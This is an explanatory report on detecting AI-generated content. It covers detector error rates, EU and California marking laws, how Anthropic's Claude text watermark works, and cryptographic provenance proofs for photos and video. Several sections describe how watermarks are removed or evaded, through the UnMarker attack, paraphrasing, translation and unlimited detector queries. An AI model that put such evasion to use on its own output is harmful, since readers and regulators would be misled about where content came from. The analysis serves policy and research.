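Frank and colleagues' survey measured what readers believe by default, which a test of software cannot measure. Participants in all three countries rated most items as human, whatever their origin. Because participants had been told to look for fakes, the researchers suspect that people do worse outside the study, where nobody warns them. But a news article in daily life comes with a source and context, which might help.

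Field samples show how detectors perform on the writing that institutions receive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both had very low false positive rates when only "AI" verdicts were counted. Also counting "mixed" and less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. An admissions office that interprets an accurate detector's output too broadly could therefore accuse many honest applicants.

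The researchers could not measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they did not know which applicants had used AI. False positives are becoming hard to measure too. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of academic texts from 2023–2025 labelled as human-written and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. Some of those flags may be correct, since the writers could have used AI without saying so. Desai and colleagues had the same problem with 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of them, and the researchers could not independently check who wrote those articles.

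## What marking laws require and how the findings bear on them

The European Union and California now require AI providers to mark what their systems generate. Both laws set standards in general terms such as "robust", and the Symposium's experiments and proofs help show what providers can realistically deliver.

### The European rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. An amendment that came into force on 27 July gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters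 into force, amending the AI Act*. Faegre Drinker gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) define reliability as how accurately a provider's methods identify its own content under normal conditions, and robustness as how accurately they do so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. Providers do not have to use techniques that are not yet on the market. The marking duty does not cover source code, very short outputs such as captions, or "standard editing" such as grammar correction.

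The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns this into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other providers must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The final version, which the European Commission published on 10 June, requires providers to:

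- attach digitally signed metadata to any file that can hold it
- add an imperceptible watermark to everything except very short text, with 200 tokens as the cut-off for plain text
- offer a detector free of charge, although they may limit the detector for plain text to verified experts such as journalists and researchers
- make their detectors work with those of other providers by 2 February 2027.

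The Code sets no numerical pass mark. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their watermarks against benchmarks of their own. The best watermark survived the UnMarker attack 43% of the time, and nobody can therefore say whether that meets the requirement.

### California's standard

SB 942, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), covers images, video and audio but not text. Large providers must put a hidden disclosure in this content and offer users a visible one. Both disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. According to TechInformed, the hidden disclosure must also, where feasible, identify the provider, system, version and time of creation, and include a unique identifier.

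The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, moved the date to 2 August 2026 (Zafar, *California's AI Transparency Act Explained*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature also bars hosting platforms from knowingly offering AI systems that omit the disclosures.

### How Anthropic marks Claude's output

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) cites the EU law as the reason for watermarking. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit watermarking to one region.

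The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It changes only the source of the randomness used to pick each word, whereas the favoured-word method adds a bonus to some words' scores.

A simplified version has a single round. The software draws two candidate words using the model's own probabilities. It uses the secret key and the last few words to assign every word a 0 or a 1, then adds the candidate with the higher number to the text, choosing at random if they tie. In unmarked text, about half the words have a 1. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% probability, the two candidates differ half the time, which raises the chance of a 1 to 62.5%. If one word has a 99% probability, the chance rises only to about 50.5%. The full method runs many such rounds for each word, and the detector checks whether the numbers across the whole text are higher than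 expected by chance.

Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affects answer quality by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers. Those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from other users' ratings.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers all text from supported models, including text that customers get through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has extended it to models as old as Claude Opus 3. Six of the older models may not apply it reliably if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model varies its word choice.

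Files such as PNG and JPEG images get Content Credentials, a signed record that anyone can check with a free tool. The Code normally requires an invisible watermark on images as well, but Anthropic describes only the signed record and does not explain the difference. The text detector is in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and to businesses that need it for compliance.

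A positive result means only that Claude was probably involved at some point. The detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Proofreading usually changes too few words to register, though more editing makes a positive result more likely. The detector can miss short passages and text that someone has heavily paraphrased or mixed with other writing.

The European Commission lists AI translation among the edits that need no mark, but a person's article still carries the watermark after Claude translates it, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. An editor who takes the watermark as a sign of machine authorship would be wrong about that article.

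Google uses its SynthID watermarks on text, photographs, audio and video, according to United Nations University. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya et al., 2026) reports that, as of September 2025, OpenAI had built a text watermark but decided against deploying it. Its stated concerns included false positives, stigma for non-native speakers who use its models legitimately, and how easily people could remove the watermark. OpenAI had also announced plans to attach Content Credentials to its images.

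### Reliability on unaltered content

The research supports the reliability requirement more than the others. With a secret key, a provider can calculate a watermark's false positive rate in advance. The exemptions for code and very short outputs also make sense, because both give the model too few free choices to embed a watermark.

The 200-token cut-off is more ambitious. In the favoured-word example, a detector with a strict threshold missed about 41% of marked 200-token texts. SynthID-Text uses a different method and may do better, but Anthropic has given no error rates for Claude. The Code acknowledges the problem and cites the lower reliability of text watermarks as the reason for letting providers restrict access to their text detectors.

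The Code makes detection that doesn't rely on marks optional, because its drafters judged such detection not mature enough to meet the legal requirements. That judgment seems too harsh for ordinary AI prose of a few hundred words, on which the best commercial detectors now make very few errors. It is fairer for images and for text that imitates a particular author.

### Robustness and difficulty of removal

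People who aren't trying to hide anything still crop pictures and reword sentences. The evidence that watermarks survive such edits is fairly encouraging. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's experiment, for example, random edits to up to a fifth of the words barely affected the watermark. However, they tested an older scheme, so the result is only a rough guide to the watermarks companies use today.

The Code goes further, including paraphrasing, translating a text into another language and back, and printing and scanning in its list of "typical processing operations". Anthropic says paraphrasing and translation can remove its watermark. A signatory can meet this part of the Code only because it requires only what is technically feasible.

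UnMarker is the strongest evidence that a determined attacker can remove watermarks. Few people would call the watermarks it defeated "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but the experiment does not show how well Google's or Meta's would resist the attack.

If commercial watermarks are equally weak, a provider could still argue that it had done everything feasible. Fábrega and colleagues object that a feasibility requirement gives engineers a standard that keeps changing and no guidance on which edits a watermark most needs to survive. One watermark may survive cropping but not compression, and another may survive compression but not cropping, so neither is more robust overall. Robustness also can't be the only goal, because the most robust visible mark would cover the whole picture.

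For malicious attacks, the Code has providers measure whether they can tell that someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where content came from. Detecting such tampering is a more realistic goal than making marks permanent. Tripwire-WM, which reports a forgery when the watermark does not match the picture, is one way a provider might do this.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem on tracing users has little bearing on Claude's watermark, which contains no information about the user. The theorem also requires an undetectable watermark, but a method like Anthropic's makes the same supposedly random choice whenever the preceding words are the same, so someone who repeated a prompt often enough might notice the pattern.

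### Detection by other people

The guidelines require the means of detection to be available to people who may be exposed to the content. Security research gives providers a reason to hesitate, because unlimited queries help attackers evade a detector. They also weaken protections against forgery, such as Tripwire-WM's. The Code encourages query limits, which would slow attackers but still let a reader check a single suspicious picture.

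Readers also cannot know which company's detector to try. If 20 providers each ran a detector with a false positive rate of 1%, and the errors were independent, a reader who tried them all would get at least one false alarm on 18% of human-made items. If each detector's rate were one in a million, the combined rate would be 0.002%. A rate that looks acceptable for one company can therefore be far too high for a shared system.

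Under the Code, providers can meet the February 2027 deadline by running a joint detector, adopting a standard way to pass queries to one another's detectors, or adding a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use. With a signpost, there is no need to run every detector, but attackers can read it too. The Code also requires that the signpost not weaken the other watermarks.

### Models whose operators add no mark

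A determined person does not need an attack like UnMarker if an unmarked model meets their needs. Fábrega and colleagues report that every existing watermark for openly released models is trivial to remove, and that nobody knows whether a better one is possible.

The laws cover some of these models. A company that offers a public service built on an open model has the same duties under Article 50(2) as any other provider, and California's rule for hosting platforms may make unmarked models harder to find. But the Code requires providers of open-source systems only to tell users in the documentation not to remove metadata. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, pressed for stronger requirements on open models during the drafting. Neither law can do much about copies that people have already downloaded.

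These gaps limit what anyone can infer from a missing mark. Suppose 20% of the pictures a newspaper receives are AI-generated and its detectors find marks on 60% of those. About 9% of the pictures with no detected mark would still be AI-generated. If the detectors found marks on 95% of AI-generated pictures, that figure would fall to about 1%. The remaining fakes would also come disproportionately from people who had taken care to avoid marking, whose fakes a newspaper most needs to catch.

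### Signed records and edited photographs

Signed metadata has the opposite weakness to a watermark. It is very hard to forge, but a screenshot, a format change or an ordinary re-save can remove it. The Code therefore also requires a watermark for files that may circulate online.

Edits also invalidate an ordinary signature, so Content Credentials let the editing program sign a new record of what it did. The viewer then has to trust that program. Three papers from the 2025 Symposium replace this trust with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a photograph, it works as follows:

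1. The camera computes a hash of the original picture, which is a short fingerprint of the data, and signs it.
2. An editor crops the picture, for example to remove a bystander.
3. The editor's computer produces a proof that it holds a picture with a valid camera signature, and that the stated crop turns that picture into the published one.
4. A reader's software checks the proof against the published picture and the camera's public key. It never receives the original, so the bystander stays private.

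Proving that the signed hash belongs to the original takes the most computation. A 30-megapixel photograph contains about 90 million colour values, and the proof has to account for all of them. In VerITAS, Datta, Chen and Boneh designed a proof system for signatures on this much data. Della Monica and colleagues kept memory use low in *Trust Nobody* by using the fact that each region of a cropped or resized picture depends on only a small region of the original.

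Video adds another problem, because compression changes the pixel values even when nobody has edited the footage. *Eva*, by Zhang and colleagues, therefore includes the compression in the proof. It processes the video piece by piece and folds each step into a running proof, so memory use does not grow with the length of the video.

| System | Material | Time to produce the proof | Computing needed |
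|---|---|---|---|
| VerITAS, signed by a camera | 30-megapixel photograph | Just over 13 minutes | About $0.54 of rented computing |
| VerITAS, signed by a more powerful computer | 30-megapixel photograph | Just over 3 minutes | About $0.13 of rented computing |
| *Trust Nobody* | 30-megapixel photograph | About 41 minutes | An eight-core PC, using under 4 GB of memory |
| *Eva* | 2-minute video at 1280 × 720 | About 2.4 hours | Consumer hardware |

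Checking a VerITAS proof takes less than a second. The computation is practical for a newspaper that publishes a few important photographs a day, but not for a platform that processes millions. Eva takes time in proportion to the video's length, so an hour of footage would take about three days.

The proofs help honest photographers more than they hinder forgers. They show which edits were made to a published picture after a particular device signed it, but a person could still use a signing camera to photograph an AI image on a screen. An AI company could use the same method to keep its "AI-generated" record valid through later edits, but a user who wanted to hide the picture's origin could publish it without the proof. European law does not require such proofs, since under the guidelines providers need not keep a full history of edits.

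### The case for mandates, and the case that they promise too much

Few companies have a commercial reason to mark their output. In one survey that Fábrega and colleagues cite, 30% of ChatGPT users said they would stop using it if OpenAI added a watermark. A company that adds one alone risks losing those users to a competitor, whereas a law puts the same duty on every provider in the market. Anthropic's announcement is good evidence that a legal duty works, because the company says it added the watermark to comply with the law. The benefit also extends beyond Europe, since Claude's users everywhere now get marked text.

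Fábrega and colleagues also show how far lawmakers' expectations can exceed what the technology can do. They analysed 43 US and EU bills and laws dating from January 2022 to January 2025, seven of which had passed. Fourteen required some form of imperceptible disclosure, but only two of those acknowledged that someone would need a way to detect it. Ten of the 43 mentioned robustness, but none mentioned any other technical property or dealt with false positives or forgery.

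Seven of the documents banned the removal of disclosures. Compressing an image can accidentally destroy a watermark, so a literal reading of such a ban could make ordinary behaviour illegal. It could also deter researchers from running experiments like UnMarker, without which the public would have to rely on the companies' own tests. The Code is narrower. Signatories' terms of use must prohibit intentional tampering with metadata, with exceptions for security audits and research, and signatories must not sell tools made for stripping marks.

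Courts and regulators could also overestimate how much a watermark proves. Fábrega and colleagues point out that, because most watermarks are forgeable, a company's watermark on a picture does not prove that the company's model made it. A company cannot necessarily use its watermark to claim a picture either, because with most schemes someone can construct a key that makes an existing picture appear to have been watermarked all along. A court or regulator would need the exact check that Zhao and colleagues describe, or other evidence such as the provider's own logs.

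Some of these criticisms apply less to the European rules than to the American bills, because the Commission's guidelines and the Code, both published after the study's cut-off date, require working detectors, tests on content from other sources and checks for tampering. They do not specify how robust a watermark has to be, so national authorities will have to decide that when they assess a provider's tests.
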